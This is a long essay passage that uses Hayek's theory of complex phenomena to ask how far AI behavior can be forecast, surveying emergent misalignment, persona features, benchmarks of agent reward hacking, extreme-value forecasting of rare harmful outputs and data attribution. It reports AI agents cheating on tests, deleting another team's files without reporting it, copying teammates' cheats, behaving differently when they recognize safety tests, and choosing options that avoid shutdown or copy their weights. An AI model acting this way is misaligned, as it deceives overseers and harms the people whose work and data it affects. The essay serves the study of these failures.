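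The loss can also be a good guide to behavior within one experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the harmful examples fell. They then varied how the learning rate changed during training, but found no run with an equally low loss and clearly better behavior. This is evidence against treating loss and behavior as unrelated. But all these runs started from one model and used one data set, so the loss mainly indicated how far each run had gone down a similar path. If the data had contained good advice instead of bad, an equally low loss would not have indicated the same behavior.

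Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein that found misalignment consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, with the effect concentrated in the largest ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and warns that some of it may come from the data sets and the evaluation. Betley and colleagues themselves got more misaligned answers when they asked the model to reply as Python code, which resembled its training examples.

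The dependence on model size makes these results easier to reconcile, since Betley and colleagues also saw almost no effect in weaker models. The effect seems to be real in some capable models, but its rate depends on the model, data and questions, so we shouldn't expect the same rate with a different combination.

### One direction, many behaviors

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model's different kinds of malicious answers have more in common than their malice, so predicting them doesn't require studying each kind separately. The researchers worked at OpenAI and could look inside GPT-4o. They broke a layer's activity down into 2.1 million features, each a direction in the space of possible activity, much like the features Anthropic used to trace circuits. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity had increased most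 in misaligned models, turned each one up or down, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest was a feature that is normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, which the researchers named the "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature's activation was also enough to separate all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

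Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, one of many kinds of character the model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. Such a character is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it is an easy way to lower the loss, but this strengthens the character's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

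In Weaver's terms, this looks like a problem of simplicity, where one quantity depends on another, though that doesn't make the network simple. A thermostat setting predicts the temperature of a house quite well, but only because a boiler and pipes connect the two. Here, pretraining connected bad advice, cruelty and the desire for power. Someone who knows about the feature can predict a good deal without tracing those connections.

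One number isn't enough to describe how a model misbehaves, though. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and none of their profiles matched the effect of any single feature. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while turning up a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The researchers also began their search with models they already knew to be misaligned, which is easier than finding an unknown problem. Not every internal measurement works, either. *An Emergent Mirage* found that gradient size and the similarity between weight updates did not reliably change when the behavior did.

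These findings support a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a capable model on subtly wrong advice about a new subject, such as gardening. A forecaster could predict that the model will give malicious answers to some questions unrelated to gardening, that persona features will become more active, and that a few hundred good examples will largely reverse the change. (In OpenAI's experiment, 120 examples of secure code were enough.) Each part could turn out to be false. The failed replications show that the first part would often be false for smaller open models, so the forecaster has to state which models the prediction covers.

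The forecaster would do less well on particular questions. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each question before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answer would become, and could account for 20 to 50 percent of the variation. The pattern itself also surprised researchers in 2025. Hayek's spectator recognizes a ball game because he already knows the rules. Researchers learned this rule by watching what happened, and they may not know the rules for the next kind of training.

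All of this is better evidence about behavior than about goals. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The clearest demonstrations of learned goals come from small agents in games, where a researcher can list the likely goals and move the coin to tell them apart, but nobody has such a list for a large language model. The argument about the loss also applies to behavioral tests, since two models can give the same answers on every test and differ in a situation that no test includes.

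Internal measurements can sometimes reveal such a difference. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data with only 5 percent bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, but the models still scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Models gave misaligned answers only when at least 25 percent of the data was bad health advice or at least 75 percent was insecure code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0 percent on the misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

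## Can behavior be forecast statistically, as insurers forecast deaths?

Hayek thought that statistics had little to offer where complexity is organized, except when someone has records of many complex structures of the same kind and can treat each whole structure as one element. A biologist can find out how often two traits occur together in a species without knowing how the animals develop, much as Weaver's insurer counts deaths. People use a popular AI model many millions of times a day, so researchers can treat each conversation or task as one case and count how often the model cheats or gives out dangerous information.

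Hayek did not expect much from statistical forecasts of behavior. In *The theory of complex phenomena*, he imagined that computers were natural objects found in large numbers, and argued that no amount of data on their inputs and outputs would let anyone predict their behavior without the theory behind their design. The introduction to a reprint of the essay adds that knowing the computers' code would also suggest different hypotheses to test statistically. Hayek's argument is strong against predicting what a computer will do with a particular input, but weaker against predicting only a rate, as insurers do.

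An insurer can trust its estimate of the death rate if it has many cases, the deaths are nearly independent, and the people in its records resemble the people it insures. It also has to be able to tell whether someone has died, which is easier than telling whether a model has cheated.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the task properly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The two highest rates in this selection come from a news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

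| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

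Luck can't explain a range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. Smaller differences are harder to judge, because runs of the same scenario are not independent samples of everything an agent might do. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 percent could mean that it cheats in 8 percent of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Suppose Gray Swan had run each scenario ten times. If the rate were the same in every scenario, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points, and more runs of the same scenarios would reduce the error. If all the cheating were in two scenarios, a different choice of 25 could easily have given a rate 5 points higher or lower, and only adding scenarios would reduce the error.

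The rate also depends on the agent's instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5 percent with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more often when told not to. Insurers could not forecast deaths reliably if rewording a policy changed the death rate this much.

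Forecasting is also difficult because measured rates of cheating depend partly on how it is detected. Kouremetis reports two earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs, compared with 37.1 percent of successful runs in his own study under ordinary instructions. These percentages come from different models and do not all have the same denominator, but detection also affects them. The 0.3 percent figure came from the US standards agency, NIST, which cautions that its cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, used a language model to search its agents' records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

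### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Measured rates are most useful for common events. If a thousand test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or three million failures in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same number of queries.

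For each query, the researchers measured the probability of a failure, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording whether a failure occurred. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 will probably pass a single test, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.0001. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without generating thousands of answers.

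They then looked only at the riskiest queries. Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records, and they use extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the size of the sample. Applied to elicitation probabilities, one version of the theory gives

−log *p*(*n*) = *K n*^(−*c*)

where *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The constants *K* and *c* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest values, after rescaling.

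In a made-up example, the riskiest query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Chance of failure on the riskiest query |
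|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A company that tried the first thousand queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, underestimated it 72 percent of the time, evidently because the scores of ordinary queries are a poor guide to those of the worst ones.

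The method also worked for misaligned choices. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option would give the model power, protect it from shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a bell curve.

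A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is too imprecise for setting insurance premiums, but it is still useful to a company deciding whether to release a model. Without one, the company often has only a test that produced no failures, and can't tell how close the model came to failing. Small risks also add up over many queries. If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

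The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. This assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because attackers whose requests fail will try something else.

### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is the kind of luck that cancels out over many cases. They gave one model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

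error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a programming agent's code passes a test in 90 percent of attempts. With a score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.10, and nine tenths of it is variance. Averaging ten attempts reduces the variance to 0.009 but leaves the squared bias at 0.01. If the agent's code fails the test every time, all of the error is bias, and averaging more attempts doesn't reduce it.

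The researchers confirmed this by having o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times. When they averaged groups of up to 32 answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group and the bias didn't change. The insurer's law holds for a single model here because the answers are separate draws from the same probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more random when the model reasoned longer or took more actions, in all the models and tasks they tried. The pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it isn't only because difficult questions need more reasoning. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and more random errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI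 on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, that is fairly good news for forecasting, since random failures produce stable rates. But their tasks all had a known right answer, and they say that training on them did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors would dominate. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun made this kind of error, failing the same way in level after level. Averaging is also impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

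### A million uses of one model

Everyone who uses a model relies on the same weights, but this doesn't always make the model's failures correlated. Suppose a company has found that its model fails in 1 percent of tasks, and new tasks keep arriving independently in the same mix. The 1 percent already includes the effect of the shared weights, so they don't make the forecast less accurate. They can make it less accurate when something changes for everybody at once, for instance when an attacker discovers a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards and posts it online.

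Statisticians express the damage as an effective sample size. If every pair among *n* cases has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as an average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For a million uses with a correlation of 0.01, this is 1,000,000 divided by about 10,001, or roughly 100. A billion uses would also count as roughly 100, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

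A correlation of 0.01 can easily arise. Suppose a working attack circulates in half of all months, and 2 percent of uses fail in those months while none fail in the others. The average failure rate is 1 percent, and the correlation between two uses in the same month is about 0.01. With a million uses a month, a forecaster who assumes independence will predict 10,000 failures, give or take 100. The actual number will be either zero or about 20,000. The forecaster could do much better by finding out whether an attack is circulating, but can't learn that in advance from past totals.

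The problem is worse for a model that doesn't exist yet, since all its uses share one unknown rate. Google's three models in the table above had rates of 8.0, 18.6 and 62.8 percent. Anyone predicting the rate of the company's next model from these has a sample of three, however many runs went into each figure. Training runs can also produce different behavior by chance, which adds to the uncertainty.

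Spreading tasks over several companies' models helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choices would have agreed a third of the time. In another set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. (These agreement rates can't be substituted for ρ in the formula.) Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

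Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications using real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, so the 20 firms gave applicants about as many chances as five or six firms ranking at random. Some of this agreement may be justified, because a few applicants may be unsuitable for the job by any standard. But the models also agreed on their mistakes, since their deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated.

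Shared errors may also affect counts of misbehavior. In the multiple-choice data, a model judging other models overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A language model that searches for cheating could have similar blind spots, and checking its work with a second model might not reveal them.

### Cheating that spreads

Life insurers worry about epidemics because one death can then make others more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found something similar among AI agents that share their work, in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents.

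Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier work to look at. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. An AI reviewer's rejection of the cheat offered limited protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated afterward. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new problems. When given an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose earlier record had also been empty.

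In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. At least part of this difference comes from neighbors influencing each other, since some of the experiments changed only the label on a cheat. Neighbors might also resemble each other for other reasons.

A rough calculation shows how much the spread of cheating then depends on who can see whose work. Suppose that 2 percent of the 256 agents, or about five, cheat without any example, and that every agent who sees a cheat copies it with probability 0.44. (Vaid's figure is not quite such a probability, because an agent can have several cheating neighbors.) If one other agent sees each cheat, the total rises to about nine cheaters. If two others see it, the total is more than 40. If three see it, each cheat leads on average to more than one new cheat, and cheating spreads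 through much of the network.

The agents and their individual tendencies are the same in all three cases, and only the connections differ. By Hayek's definition, such a network is therefore itself organized complexity. His exception is for populations of separate structures, so it fits a million people who each use a model alone much better than it fits a thousand agents working on one project. Testing the agents one at a time would give the same low rate however they were connected.

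### Tests and real use

A large sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. If applicants for life insurance quit smoking only for the week of their medical exam, the insurer's records would make its customers look healthier than they are. Recent models are increasingly able to recognize safety tests, which creates a similar problem. Suppose a model recognizes four tests out of five and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5 percent of all other tasks. The tests will show a cheating rate of 1 percent, and running a million of them will only make the company more confident in the wrong number. Tests could also overstate the rate, if a model cheats more in tasks that it treats as artificial.

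Even a model that doesn't notice it is being tested may face different tasks in use. The headline of Cawley's (2026) report, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends Gray Swan's results to settings where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that gives this some support, as models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. A high rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is therefore a reason for concern, but the study doesn't provide a way to convert 8 percent on those tasks into a rate for, say, running a power station.

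A rate also leaves out how much harm each event does. A life insurance policy pays a fixed sum, but one case of cheating may waste a few minutes and another may destroy a company's data. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI is concerned that more capable models could do greater damage without cheating any more often.

User reports give some idea of severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted by type and harm. About 41 percent described negligible damage and 3.4 percent described severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about a disaster than about a nuisance. The collection also can't provide a rate, as an insurer's claims and customer list would,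 because it doesn't include the number of uses in which nothing went wrong.

### What an insurer could cover

The safest forecasts concern a fairly common and clearly defined behavior in one existing model, such as how often it will refuse requests next month. They require that users keep asking for similar things and that copies of the model don't influence one another. A company can then estimate the rate from a sample of real use, without artificial tests, and revise it regularly, as insurers revise their mortality tables. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling real use for rare behaviors too. A company that tracked the highest elicitation probability among its users' queries could estimate how much longer it can run the model at low risk.

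Monitoring real use removes much of the mismatch between tests and deployment, but it means learning from failures or near failures as they happen. This is acceptable for a wrong refund or a deleted file, but it is a poor way to learn about a failure the company couldn't recover from.

A forecaster can predict patterns more safely than totals for a new model or a large team of agents. Vaid's results support the prediction that cheating will occur in clusters and become more common if more agents can see one another's cheats. The number of cheaters among the next thousand agents depends on the model, the instructions and the network, so a rate from a different combination may be far off.

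The insurer's method works worst for learned goals. Suppose a model would work toward an outcome that nobody intended, but only in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Every copy has the same goal, so a million uses give little more evidence about it than one. The copies would have behaved the same way so far without the goal, so finding it requires creating the right situation or examining the network itself.

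## Why is behavior hard to predict when every weight is recorded?

Unlike an insurer, who can't look inside customers to see when they will die, a developer can look up every number in a neural network. Networks are therefore a good test of Hayek's view that prediction mainly lacks facts, and that "modern computers" could do the calculations. In his 1974 lecture, he recalled sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen who held that the mathematical price of a good depends on so many circumstances that only God can know it.

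A developer can have nearly complete information about a training run. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write, because the developer chose the update rule and can record every weight, gradient and training example. The largest networks in the seed experiments of van der Wal and colleagues had 410 million weights and trained for 143,000 steps, so recording every weight at every step of one run would produce about 59 trillion numbers. No economist has had a comparable record of a market. Yet training still produces behavior that surprises the people who ran it, so the difficulty of predicting that behavior must come from something other than missing facts.

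### Missing facts and missing theory

In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, the philosopher Scott Scheall calls this other obstacle a theory problem, which scientists have when their theory itself has gaps. He distinguishes it from a data problem, where they can't find the values to put into the theory. In *On the Method Appropriate to Hayek Studies*, Scheall notes that both terms are his own and that Hayek discussed the data problem at length, but Scheall thinks the theory problem also follows from Hayek's method.

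Suppose the price of wheat depended only on rainfall, stocks and demand. Someone who knew how the three combine, but none of their current values, could predict that a drought would raise the price but not by how much. Someone else might have perfect figures for rainfall and stocks but not know that demand matters. Scheall grades predictions from 0, if they rule out no outcomes, to 1, if they rule out all but one. He argues that philosophy alone can't determine which of these two people will predict better.

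Hayek's economist is like someone with a theory and no figures. A researcher studying a trained network has all the figures and an exact rule for how each training step changed them, but lacks a theory that connects them to behavior. Scheall's theory problem includes not knowing how the parts connect, or how far they can change before one kind of order replaces another. For example, researchers learned by experiment, not from theory, that shuffling 5 percent of GPT-2's weights did little harm and shuffling 50 percent ruined the model.

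### Prediction by running the program

Taken literally, Hayek's claim about computers is right. Given the starting weights, the data in their original order, the settings and the update rule, a computer will derive the final weights. An exact rerun must also fix the order in which parallel processors add numbers, because a different order changes the rounding. Given a prompt and fixed random choices in sampling, the computer will then derive the answer.

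These predictions are perfect, but making them requires repeating the full computation. Predicting Chinchilla's weights this way would take another 6 × 10²³ operations, as many as its training took. Hayek didn't always treat calculation as the easy part, either. According to Lewis (2017), Hayek's most prominent argument in psychology against reducing the mind to its parts was computational. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek held that any device that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies, so a brain could never fully explain itself.

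Running some calculations may be the only way to learn their results. Nobody has shown that this is true of training in general, and scaling laws can be used to predict at least one result, the loss, without doing the full training run.

Running the program is still a valuable way to predict behavior. A developer can run a copy of a model on any prompt before releasing it, whereas the players in Hayek's ball game can't play the match in private beforehand. But it is hard to know which prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. An agent's situation also includes files, websites and other people's replies, and it depends partly on what the agent has already done.

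These missing facts are the kind Hayek described. They are spread among millions of users, and many don't exist yet when the developer releases the model, so the data problem remains for a deployed model even though the developer has every weight. The theory problem remains for a model that hasn't been trained yet, because nobody can reliably work out from the recipe alone how it will behave, even in a situation the developer can describe completely.

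### Computers found in nature

Hayek also doubted that a machine could be predicted from the outside. In the 1964 essay, he imagined computers found in nature and argued that statistics on their inputs and outputs can't replace the mathematical knowledge built into them. He was criticizing scientists who tried to understand living organisms through such statistics.

*Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, the introduction to a reprint of the essay, points out that someone who knows a computer's code can describe the computer in terms of algorithms instead of electrons. Developers write the code that trains a neural network, but nobody writes the procedures the network learns, and a list of its weights is more like a list of electrons than like code.

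Neural networks are evidence against Hayek's claim because they learn working procedures from inputs and outputs. For instance, the network that learned modular addition correctly answered sums that were not in its training data. If one of Hayek's natural computers did modular addition, a network could learn to predict its outputs without anyone supplying the trigonometry.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, ran what amounts to Hayek's thought experiment, with the training procedure as the natural computer. The input was a list of which of 50,000 small photographs were in the training set. The output was the margin by which the trained network preferred the correct label for one test photograph to the best wrong label. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the photographs and fitted the formula

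margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θⱼ

where the sum runs over the photographs in the training set and θⱼ is the contribution of photograph *j*. The formula contains nothing about layers or gradients, or even about what the photographs show. For new random halves, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on them. (An earlier study, *ModelPred* (2021), tried something more ambitious, training one network to predict another's weights from its training data.)

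The formula also predicted the effect of removing chosen photographs. For half of the test photographs, the researchers could make the network's answer wrong by removing fewer than 200 training photographs, or 0.4 percent of the total. For example, if the margin is 1.5 and 150 photographs contribute 0.01 each, removing them brings the margin to zero.

A plain sum works surprisingly well. If we treat the training photographs as the parts, training comes close to a mere aggregate in Wimsatt's sense, at least for sets of this kind. The resulting network can still be organized if we treat its weights as the parts.

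Hayek's claim is therefore too strong, but the experiment has limits that he might have pointed to. It was practical only because training one network took about 17 seconds. One machine with eight processors could train 40,000 networks a day, so the 300,000 would take it about a week. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run that many times. The formula also predicts an average over seeds, and an average would be a poor guide to any one of the 100 copies of BERT, whose scores on reversed sentences varied so widely. For some computers, statistical prediction would fail completely. Cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody without the key can predict the output from any practical number of examples.

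A defender of Hayek can correctly reply that a network trained to imitate a natural computer may predict it without explaining it, which leaves people with two machines they don't understand instead of one. But Hayek's claim was about prediction, and *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* notes that he regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing. A better defense is that the network succeeded by acquiring the knowledge Hayek said was necessary, since researchers later found the trigonometry in its weights. On this view, he was right that prediction needs the theory, but he was wrong to think that inputs and outputs can't supply it.

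An explanation can also reveal exceptions that a copy misses. Suppose a natural computer adds correctly except when one of the numbers is 7,919. A network trained on sums without 7,919 would probably predict the computer's output perfectly until that number came up, but someone who had read the code would know about the exception. Hayek's argument is therefore weak for inputs that resemble the recorded ones and much stronger for unusual ones, where two models with the same loss can also behave differently.

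### Predicting one model from its training data

Data attribution means predicting a model's behavior from its training data. *Datamodels* used only the inputs and outputs of training, but a developer also has a record of what happened in between. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used that record to predict how a particular model would have turned out if its training data had been slightly different. They fixed the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the prediction didn't have to average over random seeds.

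The method gives each training example *i* an importance *wᵢ*, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is left out. A result *f*, such as the loss on one test question, depends on all these numbers. The method calculates how fast *f* changes with each importance, and predicts that leaving out a set of examples *S* will change the result by

Δ*f* ≈ −Σ ∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*

with the sum running over the examples in *S*. If the rates for two examples are −0.002 and 0.0005, leaving out both should raise the loss by 0.0015.

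Calculating these rates is hard because an example used early in training affects every later step. The program works backward from the final weights to the first update, finding how much each step affected the next. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made this practical for models with up to 2 billion weights. *GUILD* (2026), which applies the method to robots that learn from demonstrations, explains that the program saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them, so it doesn't have to store every intermediate network.

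Ilyas and Engstrom tested the forecasts by retraining models without a random 1 percent of their data. For image networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. A correlation of 1 would mean the method put all the retrained models in the right order. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

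This is the best evidence for Hayek's optimism about computers, because a complete record and a lot of calculation produced almost exact predictions of runs that nobody had yet carried out. But the calculation takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, whereas retraining it once without the examples takes about as much as one run. The method saves computing only for questions about many sets of examples, since one calculation covers them all, while retraining for a thousand sets would take a thousand runs.

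Each new test question needs another calculation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the number of calculations by combining questions. One backward pass can measure any weighted sum of the results for different questions, so a few well-chosen sums can approximate the separate results. Their method did better than the alternatives with the same amount of computation, for an image network and a language model with 92 million weights.

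The forecasts also become less accurate as the change to the data grows, and were noticeably worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20 percent of the data. The formula treats each example's effect as fixed, but that effect depends on which other examples are present. Like any method that adds up separate effects, the formula predicts well only if training is smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's importance has a proportionate effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, though researchers can often find a variant that is.

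The problem resembles chaos, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1963. He found that nearly identical starting points can lead to very different weather. Chaos makes weather hard to forecast because forecasters can't measure the air exactly. A developer has exact records and can repeat even a chaotic training run, but a shortcut for predicting how a small change would affect that run will fail.

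Data attribution methods that use less compute require more caution. Chen and colleagues note that estimates from these methods have often agreed poorly with real retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation. The examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, but learning why they mattered may help a developer choose the next ones.

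### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues propose a more general theory called learning mechanics. It would consist of mathematical laws, derived from the basic rules of training, for coarse averages such as the loss or the typical size of a change in the weights. They accept that the theory should leave out most details, because a theory that included every detail would be as complex as the system it describes.

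They compare part of this work to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of its pipe. Water moving at 10 centimeters a second through a pipe one centimeter wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and flows smoothly. At one meter a second, the number is about 10,000 and the flow is turbulent. Engineers can use the number to predict the kind of flow, but not where any particular drop will go, so it is a precise example of what Hayek called pattern prediction.

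The most useful result so far lets developers find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a wider one. In an ordinary setup, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so a rate tuned on a small network is too high for a wide one. Theorists worked out how to change the training settings with width so that even an infinitely wide network would still learn features. Under their rule, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows. They derived the rule before developers put it to use, but the theory doesn't fully explain why it works so well at ordinary widths.

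In another case, the observation came before the theory. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 250 each step lands on the other side, one and a half times as far from the bottom. Researchers who used all the training data for every step found that the steepest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists later explained how the growing swings push the network toward flatter regions, and their equations now closely predict the weights' path.

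The program comes closest to predicting behavior in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. Simon and colleagues report that models with quite different designs produce nearly identical images from the same noise. Theories that assume a bias toward local patterns and geometric structure have made accurate numerical predictions about their behavior.

A theory of large language models is much further off, and Simon and colleagues expect it to be a "heavy lift" that takes considerable time. They describe a physics of learning, a biology of circuits and a psychology of models. The psychology covers capabilities, personality and goals, and is furthest from the physics.

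Behavior is hard to predict from weights partly because nobody can write down a formula for most of the things people care about. Simon and colleagues give the example of telling dogs from cats in a photograph, and "cheating on a task" is no easier to define in terms of weights. Studying a model's internal mechanisms can sometimes connect its weights to its behavior. Anthropic's researchers traced how a model named a state's capital and correctly predicted that swapping in another state's features would change the answer. But they had to study the mechanism in a finished model to make that prediction. Simon and colleagues hope that their theory will eventually explain how such mechanisms form during training.

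### Predicting a surprise

*Datamodels* and MAGIC have predicted results before anyone observed them, and learning mechanics has done so for the settings of a training run. But in each case, researchers had already chosen what to predict. None of these methods predicted emergent misalignment, which is a harder test because nobody had thought to ask whether training on insecure code would make a model say that AI should enslave humans.

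Data attribution might have predicted that fine-tuning on insecure code would lead to malicious answers to unrelated questions, if someone had tested for it. Before fine-tuning, a researcher could have chosen one such answer and calculated whether a small training step on the code would make it more probable. To a first approximation, this depends on the overlap between the gradients for the code and for the answer, which is also what the kernel measures in lazy training.

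There is some evidence that calculations made this early are informative. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) scored training examples using GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The early scores were about as good as the later ones for choosing useful examples, and slightly better at predicting the effects of changing the data. However, Ilyas and Engstrom found that this scoring method, among others, was only weakly related to the results of real retraining, so matching the later scores may not mean much.

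Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is also a much larger change than one small step, and the first effect of training may not last. But the more basic obstacle is choosing which answers to check. A developer could list a thousand worrying behaviors, calculate the expected effect of a new data set on each, and publish the ranking before training begins. If the behaviors at the top then appeared more often than those at the bottom, the method would have predicted behavior, including some that nobody would have connected with the data, though it would still miss any behavior that wasn't on the list.
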